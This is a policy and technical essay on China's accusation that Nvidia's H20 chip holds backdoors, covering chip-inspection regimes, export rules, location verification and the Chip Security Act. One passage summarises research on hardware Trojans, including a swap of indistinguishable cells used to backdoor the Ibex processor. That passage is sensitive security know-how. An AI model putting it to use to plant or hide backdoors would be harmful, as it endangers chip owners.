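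Whatever Nvidia submitted probably didn't decide the matter. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that the authorities had been sending companies notices discouraging use of the H20 for a few weeks, so some may have gone out before the summons. The advice was strongest for government and national security work, which is consistent with officials being worried about security. But they seem to have started discouraging purchases before they could have assessed Nvidia's evidence.

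### Source code for offices and banks

China requires much more for government computers. To get a processor onto the "safe and reliable" list, also translated as "secure and reliable", a company must submit complete development documents and code, the Financial Times reported in March 2024. That could include the processor's logic description, although the report didn't specify which files the state testing centre requires.

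The centre looks for hidden functions, but its most important criterion, according to the Financial Times, is how much of the design, development and production takes place in China. Intel could therefore hand over every file for a processor and still score badly. Chinese companies start with an advantage, which helps explain why every product on the first list was Chinese.

An earlier attempt to collect source code failed. In late 2014, China's banking regulator and industry ministry issued rules that would have required banks to replace much of their equipment with "secure and controllable" technology, aiming for 75% by 2019. The New York Times reported in January 2015 that suppliers of most computing and networking equipment would have to give Chinese officials their source code and build in ports through which officials could monitor data.

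Those ports would have provided access similar to what CAC later suspected in the H20, except that Chinese officials would have controlled it. The regulators suspended the rules in April 2015 after American and European business groups and the US government objected. The rules covered equipment sold to banks, so they are not evidence that China has demanded the layouts of AI chips.

### What Washington has asked for

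The US government has mostly asked for commercial information. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the Commerce Department sent chipmakers, designers and large buyers a questionnaire about their inventories, delivery times and bottlenecks. It also asked manufacturers to name the three largest customers for each of their main products and state each customer's share of sales. The department did not ask for source code, logic descriptions or layouts.

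Answering was voluntary, but the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said she might have to compel companies that refused. TSMC replied by the November deadline and said it had withheld information about specific customers. Its caution was understandable because a rival foundry that learned which customers mattered most to TSMC could try to win them over, and Apple would not want Samsung to know how many chips it had ordered.

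Prosecutors can legally require companies to provide information. In December 2026, Reuters' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) reported that US authorities had subpoenaed Nvidia in criminal investigations into chip smuggling. They were treating the company as a witness, according to a person familiar with the matter. Bloomberg reported that they wanted information about Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of servers made by Super Micro, an American company.

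### Judging a chip without reading its design

The foundry due-diligence rule is the closest American equivalent to a check on chip designs, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote it so that nobody has to inspect the design. Before the rule, foundries found it hard to tell when a customer had misstated a chip's performance, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Foundries have the chip's layout, but BIS noted in January 2025 that contracts could prohibit them from analysing customers' design files, and that it is hard to judge a chip's performance from a design file.

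The rule's presumption therefore covers any logic chip made with roughly 16-nanometre technology or better, unless the designer is approved or authorised. BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Sony, all from the United States, Europe, Japan or Taiwan. To be approved, a designer must satisfy a committee of several US agencies about its compliance record, ownership and ability to prevent diversion.

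An authorised designer has not yet been through this vetting. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or certain mostly allied countries and must not have a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. It must also let the foundry report its details and purchases to BIS every quarter. The foundry completes a form with questions such as whether a freight company is the final destination or someone appears to be overpaying.

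The January 2025 rule also let a foundry or an approved packaging company overcome the presumption by certifying that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS estimates the number with a simple formula:

approximate transistor count = transistors that fit in a square millimetre × area of the die

A 250-square-millimetre die made on a process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre counts as 25 billion transistors, and two of these dies in one package count as 50 billion. The foundry has to package the chips itself or rely on an approved packager's count, because a customer could otherwise order small dies and have another company combine them. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for packages without high-bandwidth memory.

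Transistor count is a crude measure of performance, because a chip can use its transistors for storage or for tasks unrelated to AI. But the foundry can calculate it from its own process and the size of the die, without learning how the chip works. BIS previously treated 50 billion transistors, combined with high-bandwidth memory, as a warning sign. It lowered the number after finding that smaller chips could also exceed the performance limits.

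Under the November 2026 rule, foundries can no longer use the transistor count for designers that are located or have their ultimate parent in China or another country of concern, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to The National Law Review. Those designers generally have to be approved or authorised. Foundries and packagers also need a licence to send a controlled data-centre chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorised.

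Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so they can avoid this requirement only if BIS approves them. Authorised status was meant to be temporary even for designers in eligible countries. In April 2026 BIS extended the deadline for applying for approved status to 31 December, according to the Federal Register. After that date, applicants can count as authorised for only 180 days.

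The new licence requirement addresses a complaint that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, made in August 2026. He said BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had left it unclear whether foundries could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without these checks.

BIS is relying on the designer's reputation when it can't easily judge the chip. This makes sense if the main danger is an unknown front company ordering chips for Huawei. It would be less useful against an established designer that lied about its customers, though such a company would also have much more to lose.

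### China's protection of layouts

China has strengthened legal protection for chip layouts, which chipmakers fear disclosing, through revised regulations that took effect on 15 October 2026. According to Reuters' *China steps up protection for chip designs in revised regulations*, applicants must now declare that their layouts are original and identify the original parts. Courts can award punitive damages for serious infringement.

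Registering a chip layout also involves giving layout material to the authorities, but registration is voluntary and gives the designer a right to sue copiers. Under the older Chinese rules, a designer that had not yet sold its chip could keep up to half of the layout's area confidential. A foreign maker that gives its files to a security regulator gets only a chance of being allowed to sell its chips.

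Layout rights wouldn't fully compensate for a leak either, because they protect the arrangement of a circuit, not the ideas behind it. China's original 2001 regulations let competitors copy a layout to analyse it, and American law has a similar exception. If an inspector passed Nvidia's logic description to a Chinese competitor, the competitor could use the ideas in a chip with a completely different layout.

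The regulations are not an export control, though the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas production of advanced chips based on Chinese designs. Since the Chinese government worries this much about Chinese layouts, it can hardly dismiss Nvidia's concern about its own layouts as an excuse.

### When the code doesn't match the product

Even complete design files show only what the maker says it built. An inspector also has to confirm that the delivered product was made from those files, which Britain found difficult with Huawei's software.

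In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its staff had British security clearance. From 2014, a board chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre oversaw its work. The staff could read source code for the telecom equipment Huawei sold in Britain.

Operators install a binary rather than the source code. The binary is the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs, and a program called a compiler produces it from the source. To check that a binary matches the source, an inspector can compile the same code again and compare the results. This works only if the maker records exactly which code, tools and settings it used. A different compiler version, or even a date stored in the file, can make the binaries differ when nobody has tampered with them.

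In 2018 and 2019, the oversight board of Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre reported that Huawei's build process was too disorderly for the centre to be confident that the code it had examined was the code used in equipment on British networks. The centre had been open for almost a decade by then, but the board could give only limited assurance that the security risks were manageable.

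Access to the code was still useful. In 2018, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. In the software of one mobile base station, it found 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, including old versions with known flaws. An engineer who fixed one copy could easily miss the others. The National Cyber Security Centre said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

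Huawei later improved its build process, and the centre matched some products to their source code. This suggests that software makers can solve the problem if they prepare for inspection from the start. For a chip's firmware, a regulator could compile the approved code under supervision and calculate a hash, a short number that in practice identifies one exact file. Buyers could then check that the firmware they received had the same hash. They would have to repeat the check after every update and would need a way to read the firmware without relying on the chip to report what it was running.

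### Comparing a chip with its layout

Researchers can check software against its source code by recompiling the code, but to check a chip against its layout, they have to remove material from the chip and photograph its circuits with an electron microscope.

In a study first released in 2022, a German-led team compared four chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre technology, with their design layouts. The team had the layouts because one of the researchers had designed the chips. They could not alter finished silicon, so he changed the layout files, creating 40 differences for his colleagues to find. They found 37, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip.

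They also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million, roughly one in 3,000. That is a good result for chips of this size, but an H100 has about 80 billion transistors. If these made up only a billion cells, probably a low guess, the same error rate would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. The H100's circuits are also much finer than those on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust could already hide a whole row of cells.

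It was unclear whether better microscopes would have caught the three missed changes. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They compared cells by the position of their vias, vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged many images of each type of cell to reduce noise. Their method found all the altered cells and produced fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. It produced more on the 65-nanometre chip because it mistook bright blemishes for vias.

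But they also found pairs of cells that look the same, or almost the same, in the images but do different things. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output from the other. For example, one might output a 1 when its two inputs differ, and the other when they match. Swapping the two would change what the chip does, and this inspection would not detect it. All four chips used libraries with such pairs, and the problem was worst at 28 nanometres.

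The team used the swaps to put a backdoor into Ibex, a small open-source processor, to show that this matters. The backdoor gives an attacker's program privileges that the processor should deny it. Nvidia's accelerators contain small control processors that use the same instruction set, RISC-V, but their designs differ from Ibex and nobody has tested this attack on them.

Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers of sensitive chips avoid the indistinguishable cells, and expect that doing so would have little effect on size or speed. Other imaging methods might also distinguish some pairs of these cells, but using them evenly over a whole chip would be expensive. X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but sufficiently detailed X-ray methods have so far required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

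Both studies assume an honest designer and look for tampering after the design is finished, for example by someone at the foundry. Beijing, however, says it is worried about the designer. If Nvidia had put a remote shutdown function into the H20's logic, TSMC would have built it as designed, and the chip would match its layout. Chinese inspectors would need to study the logic, check that the layout implements it, and then compare the layout with the silicon.

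### How many chips would inspectors have to destroy?

Electron-microscope inspection normally destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample. Inspecting one chip could reveal a change to the master patterns used to print every chip, but if someone altered only part of a shipment, the sample might not include any of the altered chips.

Suppose a fraction *p* of a large shipment has been altered, and the inspection recognises every altered chip it examines. The chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* is about:

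1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 100 chips in a shipment of 10,000 are altered, destroying 50 chips from the shipment to inspect them gives about a 39% chance of finding an altered one. Reaching 95% takes roughly 300. At $27,000 for an H200, those 300 chips would cost about $8 million, or 3% of the shipment's price. A government could afford that, but it would find it harder to pay for the imaging and sort through the false alarms. Even then, it couldn't detect swaps between identical-looking cells.

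### Trade secrets and supervised inspection

Chipmakers have good reason to worry about leaks. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole internal files from Nvidia and published some of them. Criminals then used leaked Nvidia certificates to make malicious programs look like genuine Nvidia software. A foreign regulator might keep files more secure than Nvidia did, but it might also share them with a domestic competitor or its own intelligence service. Firmware code is especially sensitive because a flaw in it could help an attacker break into chips worldwide.

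American export controls are another obstacle because they cover technology for developing and producing controlled chips, as well as the chips themselves. The H20's full logic description would probably reveal much of how the H100 works. Nvidia would therefore risk breaking American law if it gave CAC the complete design without a licence, and BIS seems very unlikely to grant one.

Trade secrets do not rule out all inspection. Supervised inspection, in which inspectors read the files in a secure room on the maker's own computers and take nothing away, would reduce the risk of leaks. American companies have already accepted such arrangements in China. Microsoft agreed in 2003 to let the Chinese government view Windows source code, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that IBM had let Chinese officials examine some of its code in a controlled room.

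Showing inspectors the design documents in a secure room wouldn't stop them from remembering what they saw, and it might still count as an export of technology under American rules. The room could also be too restrictive for a useful inspection. A modern accelerator's logic takes an enormous amount of code to describe, and inspectors would need months with professional design software to examine it properly. If Nvidia controlled the computers, a suspicious inspector would also wonder whether the files were genuine.

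An independent laboratory could hold the layout, compare it with chips chosen at random from those already delivered to customers, and report only whether they matched. This would limit what the Chinese government learned, but the two governments would have to agree on a laboratory. China is unlikely to trust one in the United States, and the FCC will soon stop accepting test results from laboratories in mainland China.

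For the H20, the most practical arrangement would probably be supervised inspection of the firmware, with hashes that buyers could check, plus microscope checks on a few chips. Nvidia would disclose much less than its full design, and the inspectors would have a reasonable chance of catching a crude backdoor. They could still miss one carefully hidden in the chip's logic, so the arrangement would not satisfy a regulator that wanted proof.

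Inspection also covers only the products that inspectors have seen. After the United States restricted Huawei's supply of foreign-made chips in May 2020, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to use replacement parts whose security the centre could not assure. That July, the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

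## Whether a chip that reports its location has a backdoor

The CAC's complaint about the H20 listed location tracking, remote shutdown and backdoors together, as if evidence for one were evidence for the others. A few days later, Nvidia similarly rejected backdoors, kill switches and spyware in a single slogan. A chip could have any one of these functions without the others, and each poses a different risk to its owner.

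### Four functions

| Function | Who knows of it | Who controls it | Can the owner refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed location reporting | The owner, the maker and usually a regulator | Whoever runs the server that checks the chip's replies | Yes if it is optional; otherwise only by not buying the chip |
| Remote monitoring of a chip's condition or use | The owner, but perhaps not customers who rent the chip | Whoever receives the data | Often, by not installing the software or by blocking its traffic |
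| Remote disabling | The owner, if the maker discloses it | Whoever can send the command or withhold a licence | Rarely, if it is built into the chip |
| Hidden access | Whoever planted it, and anyone who discovers it | The same people | No, though keeping the chip off networks may make it useless |

A backdoor is by definition hidden from the device's owner, so a location check that the buyer knows about is not a backdoor, even if the law requires it. A kill switch that the maker describes in the manual is not a backdoor either. But a data-centre operator might well fear that kill switch more than a hidden function that only reads the chip's temperature, so a chip without backdoors can still be unsafe to depend on.

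Some cases are harder to classify. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials with legal authority obtain a key to listen in. Critics called this a backdoor even though the government had announced it. Their view had some merit, because a phone's owner would know that the function existed but not when someone was using it.

An accidental flaw is not a backdoor, because nobody put it there to gain access. But if a maker finds a flaw and leaves it open for an intelligence agency, the chip's owner is no better off than if someone had planted it. If a maker discloses that its software reports location but not that it can also accept commands, only the command channel is a backdoor.

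Software updates are the most important hard case. Nvidia's chips check that their firmware carries Nvidia's digital signature, which keeps criminals from installing their own. But Nvidia could sign an update that adds a function without the owner's knowledge, and the chip would accept it. Calling the update system a backdoor would be a stretch, since owners know about it and need it for security fixes. Still, a buyer has to trust whoever can update the chip, as well as the chip as sold.

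### How a reply's delay limits distance

Location verification can work without a satellite receiver. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature, which proves which chip answered, and measures how long the answer took. Because the number is new each time, an old answer would fail the check.

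No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip must be within 1,500 km. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit through fibre is about 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit follows from the laws of physics, but the 1,000 km limit assumes that the signal went through fibre.

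Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, or 26 through fibre. A chip that answers in 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen, though it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia.

The check is less useful when the reply is slow. Cables rarely follow a straight line, networks get congested, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If these delays took up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip would be within 600 km by fibre, but the calculated limit would still be 1,000 km. They make a chip look farther away than it is, so a slow reply doesn't prove anyone has moved it. Engineers can narrow the area with several landmarks, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

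Verifying a chip's location is also harder near borders. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out a chip on the Chinese side. The method can often tell countries apart but not neighbouring buildings, and it works only if the chip's key stays secret and nobody has tampered with the system. It also doesn't show who is using the chip. Megaspeed's processors would pass the check if they stayed in Malaysia, even if Chinese companies rented them.

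### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. BillTrack50 lists nine Senate sponsors, six Republicans and three Democrats. Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, introduced the House version a week later with seven cosponsors, four of them Democrats, according to the US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The cosponsors included Bill Foster of Illinois, who has worked with Nvidia on the technical questions.

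The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act by November. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to include it in the final package, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the package's final text, and Congress had not passed it.

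The bill has become much more flexible since 2025. Under Cotton's original text, the US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the Commerce Department would have had 180 days to require location verification in exported chips. The version that Huizenga offered in June 2026, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets a deadline of one year and permits four kinds of mechanism:

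- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks with landmark servers, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

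A chip could therefore comply with the Act without reporting its location. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies, and may waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much. It may not use the Act to impose requirements on chips inside the United States. The requirements would, however, cover a controlled chip sent lawfully to China, such as an H200 for Tencent, as well as one sent to Malaysia.

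Some critics of the Act want it to be stricter. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move incriminating chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection seems right. It also supports using the landmark check, which can run at any time. The June version is also weaker than the House committee's on reporting. Under the committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, Commerce's final rule must require companies to report when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but under the June text the rule "may" require this.

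### Could the Act lead to a kill switch?

Chinese officials had a fair reason to ask about a backdoor, because the original bill would have required Commerce to study further mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip was computing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Switching a chip off would be an obvious example of modifying its functionality. If Commerce found any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have had to require them within two years of finishing its study.

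In July 2025, shortly before CAC summoned Nvidia, the redrafted *Chip Security Act* (US House of Representatives, 2025) removed both of those items and added a clause about kill switches. Under that clause, which remains in the June 2026 version, nothing in the section may be construed to "direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which limits where a chip will work.

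The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. This overstates what the clause does, because a law that doesn't direct an official to do something may still leave the official free to do it. The June text still requires Commerce to study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use, and allows it to mandate whatever improvements it then considers appropriate.

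The supporters' reading has some basis. The required mechanisms are supposed to verify whether someone has diverted a chip, which doesn't involve disabling it, and Commerce must give priority to reducing cybersecurity risks when it develops the later requirements. A court might conclude that Congress didn't mean to authorise a kill switch. But Congress could rule one out by writing that the Secretary "may not require" it.

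Foster would go further with a bill he plans to introduce next year, which would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). A government that could refuse to renew the licence would have something close to a kill switch, though the chip's owner would know about it.

### Nvidia's denial and its tracking software

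Nvidia answered CAC publicly on 5 August 2025 in a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had none of these and should not have them. He argued that building them in would give hackers and hostile governments a way to attack the chips, and he cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

Reber accepted diagnostic software that ran with the user's knowledge and consent. He said that functions for finding a lost phone differed from a hardware backdoor because the phone's user controlled them.

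Four months later Nvidia presented software of roughly this kind, now called Fleet Intelligence. Customers could choose to install it to monitor their chips across several data centres. Infobae reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling. Nvidia also said the software only read data and gave the company no way to control a customer's machines.

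CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese account based on reporting by The Register, describes how Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software works. Nvidia gives each data-centre processor a digital certificate during manufacture. The software collects the processor's power use, temperature, hardware status and configuration, along with the network delay. It uses the certificate to sign these readings and sends them to an Nvidia server. Fleet Intelligence therefore reports more than location. Power use shows roughly when a processor is busy, which an operator's customers might prefer to keep private.

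Nvidia was less open about whether it could track its chips if the law required it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the Act's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

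On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors, a sixth of the number of H200s that Reuters reported were in Hong Kong alone.

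The announcement doesn't contradict Reber's claim that the chips have no backdoor or kill switch. But it weakens his argument based on consent, because a Malaysian neocloud can now refuse the software only by giving up Nvidia's chips. It also makes it hard for the industry to claim that tracking is infeasible, though running the software on 100,000 processors with their owners' cooperation is easier than finding chips without it.

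### From American proposals to Chinese suspicions

CAC did not say outright that the H20 contained a backdoor. In August 2025, Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, claimed that the chip could be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor. Such suspicions seem to rest on the reasoning that American lawmakers want tracking and shutdown functions and these functions are feasible, so chips already sold contain them.

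The claim about lawmakers is true of location tracking and partly true of shutdown, given the original bill's wording and Foster's plans. However, the lawmakers proposed these functions publicly and for future exports. The original bill covered chips in BIS's advanced-chip entry and its equivalents, and Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall outside that entry. If anything, the proposals suggest that the lawmakers thought existing chips lacked these functions, since they wouldn't need a law to add them otherwise. An intelligence agency might know of such functions in existing chips, but the bill isn't evidence that one does.

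The claim about feasibility is also mostly true. The think tank CNAS argued in its 2024 report *Secure, Governable Chips* that AI chips already had much of the necessary technology, and Nvidia has since shown with Fleet Intelligence that it can report a chip's location without changing the hardware. A secret function would be harder to make work, because the chip would have to send its messages past Chinese engineers who can record all the traffic leaving a data centre, or wait for a command that might never reach it. The engineers might miss a few carefully hidden messages, but they would probably notice regular reports from thousands of chips.

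Motive and ability make a backdoor somewhat more likely, but they don't show that one exists. Better evidence would be suspicious firmware, unexplained network traffic or a chip that someone had shut down remotely. CAC has published nothing of this kind. The US government was also worried enough about the H20 to restrict sales in April 2025, and it would have had less reason to worry if it could monitor or disable the chips at will.

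The lack of evidence doesn't prove that the H20 has no backdoor, because inspectors can miss a carefully hidden circuit even with the design files. But the same reasoning would be grounds for rejecting almost any complicated device from a rival country. American agencies used a version of it against foreign routers.

Beijing has a better argument about what could happen later. The US government can give Nvidia orders, and Nvidia can sign new firmware. A Chinese company that depends on Nvidia's updates therefore runs a real risk, even if its chips have no hidden function today. It could refuse the updates, but it would then miss security fixes. This argument is similar to the American case against Chinese suppliers that must obey Beijing, and it deserves about as much weight. It justifies caution about depending on the H20, but not an accusation that Nvidia has already planted a backdoor in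 it.

### Can a buyer check that the function is limited?

The usual American reply is that an open, limited function is not a backdoor. This is correct if the function really is open and limited. Buyers can easily confirm that it is open, since Congress has published its bills and Nvidia advertises its software, but it is harder to confirm that it is limited.

If the tracking software is open, a buyer can read its code, compile it and install that copy. The buyer can then record what it sends and block all incoming traffic except the landmark's random number. A simple location check should produce one short, signed message each time. If the message is 100 bytes long and the chip sends one a day, no more than 36,500 bytes a year can leave this way. At that rate, stealing a model with 70 gigabytes of weights would take about 1.9 million years. But an encryption key can be as short as 32 bytes,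 so a malicious chip might still be able to hide one in a single signature.

With these precautions, a buyer could be fairly confident about what the tracking software does, but couldn't be sure that the chip or its closed firmware contained no other function. The same would be true of a chip with no location check, so this uncertainty isn't a good reason to call the check a backdoor.

The location check adds some security risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that location verification could introduce flaws that compromise the systems the chips power. The software gives attackers more code to target, and a company that would otherwise keep its chips off the internet has to open a connection. The server that collects the reports would be valuable to spies because it would list where thousands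 of advanced chips are. Using short messages and open code would reduce the risk from the added software but wouldn't protect the server.

The June text also allows site inspections, which a buyer that refused any connection might be able to accept instead. A data centre in China would then have to admit auditors acceptable to Washington, and Beijing might object to them even more than to a signed reply.

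## The claim that cyberspace should not be weaponised

Beijing's suspicion of the H20 is part of a wider complaint that the United States uses networks, software and chips as weapons. Few people would say that cyberspace should be weaponised, but those who object to it may be making any of at least four demands:

- that no government attack another country's civilian infrastructure through computer networks
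- that nobody hide functions in products sold abroad
- that no government cut off countries that depend on its suppliers
- that no armed forces use AI or networks at all

A government could meet one of these demands without meeting the others. It could leave every foreign power grid alone and still refuse to sell chips, or sell chips freely but with a hidden function inside.

### What Chinese officials have asked for

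China set out the second demand most clearly in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020), a list of proposals for companies and governments. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced it on 8 September that year, according to DigiChina's *Translation*. A month earlier, the first Trump administration had expanded its Clean Network programme, which urged other countries to keep out Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, so the initiative was probably in part a reply.

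Under the initiative, suppliers "should not install backdoors in their products and services to illegally obtain users' data" or control users' devices. They also should not exploit customers' dependence on their products or force customers to upgrade. Governments have separate duties, such as opposing operations that "impair or steal important data of other States' critical infrastructure".

The first and third demands are clearest in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which China submitted to the United Nations in July 2026. The ministry wrote that "No country shall sabotage the critical infrastructure of others through cyber means". It also complained that technology supply chains "are deliberately severed" and asked governments to keep them open. It added that no country should have to take sides.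 A ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, presented this as part of a new principle of "digital sovereignty", under which each country chooses its own technology (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 22, 2026* (2026)).

Neither document contains the word "weaponise", and neither calls for armed forces to stay out of cyberspace. The July paper only calls for countries to avoid a cyber arms race. In its 2017 *International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace*, China said it would speed up the development of its cyber force. Its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* of AI calls for human oversight of military AI rather than a ban.

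The fourth demand comes closer to what commentators say. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" at a conference in Malaysia, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao often defends Beijing's positions on foreign television, but he doesn't speak for the government. In the same remarks, he suggested a different kind of weaponisation, using China's hold on rare earths to limit America's ability to turn AI into military power.

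### The UN norms of 2015

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Two of the norms overlap with China's demands.

Under the norm on critical infrastructure, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches their obligations under international law and intentionally damages such infrastructure or impairs its services to the public. States should also, under the norm on supply chains, take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of products so that users can trust them, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and the use of "harmful hidden functions".

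The experts described the norms as voluntary and non-binding. Presidents Obama and Xi welcomed the experts' report in September 2015, when they also agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. In December, the UN General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the norms. Later UN groups open to every member reconfirmed all 11 norms, as China's coordinator for cyber affairs recalled in a May speech (Wang, 2026, *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei*).

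The talks now continue in a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism on ICTs (information and communications technologies) in the Context of International Security. It held its first plenary meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, according to *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The two governments have long disagreed about whether such talks should produce new rules. Beijing has wanted them, while Washington has generally argued that existing international law and voluntary norms are enough.

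The norms do not prohibit spying, which governments have never agreed to give up. The infrastructure norm covers damage and disruption, so it doesn't clearly cover pre-positioning, in which hackers break into a system and keep their access for possible use later. The reference to international law also leaves room for attacks on military targets in wartime. In the supply-chain norm, "integrity" means that nobody has tampered with a product, so a government does not breach the norm by refusing to sell a chip.

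Each state also decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. In the July paper, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed energy, transport, water and finance, as most governments would, but also "defense science, technology and industry". If other countries accepted that list, the rule would also protect the factories that make China's missiles.

### Who has broken into whose infrastructure?

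Of the operations that Washington attributes to China, Volt Typhoon matters most for the norm against attacking critical infrastructure. American agencies said in 2024 that the hackers had broken into utilities to be able to disrupt service in a crisis, but the agencies did not describe a completed attack. Salt Typhoon, the break-ins at telecom companies, looks like spying.

In announcing a case on 26 August 2026, the US Justice Department said that a Chinese company ran two hacking platforms and that its clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and military, according to CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026). Antena 3's *Atac cibernetic masiv în SUA*, a Romanian account based on Reuters, names the company as Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. It reports that the hackers stole data from defence contractors, financial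 institutions and universities in May 2024 and got into three Energy Department laboratories that August. It also reports that some attempts failed, including one to enter the Senate's network in March 2026, although CNA's headline lists the Senate among the places that hackers broke into.

The 2015 norms do not clearly forbid any of this, but China's own 2020 initiative opposes the theft of important data from critical infrastructure. If the American account is right, Chinese agencies have been paying for conduct that Beijing asked every government to reject.

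China's most serious accusation concerns its National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps and broadcasts the country's standard time. Phone networks, power grids and financial markets need accurate time to stay in step, so an attack on the centre could disrupt all of them. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, said the NSA had hacked the centre. Lin Jian later said the NSA had been pre-positioning the means to disrupt it, and complained that Washington had never responded, according to *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times.

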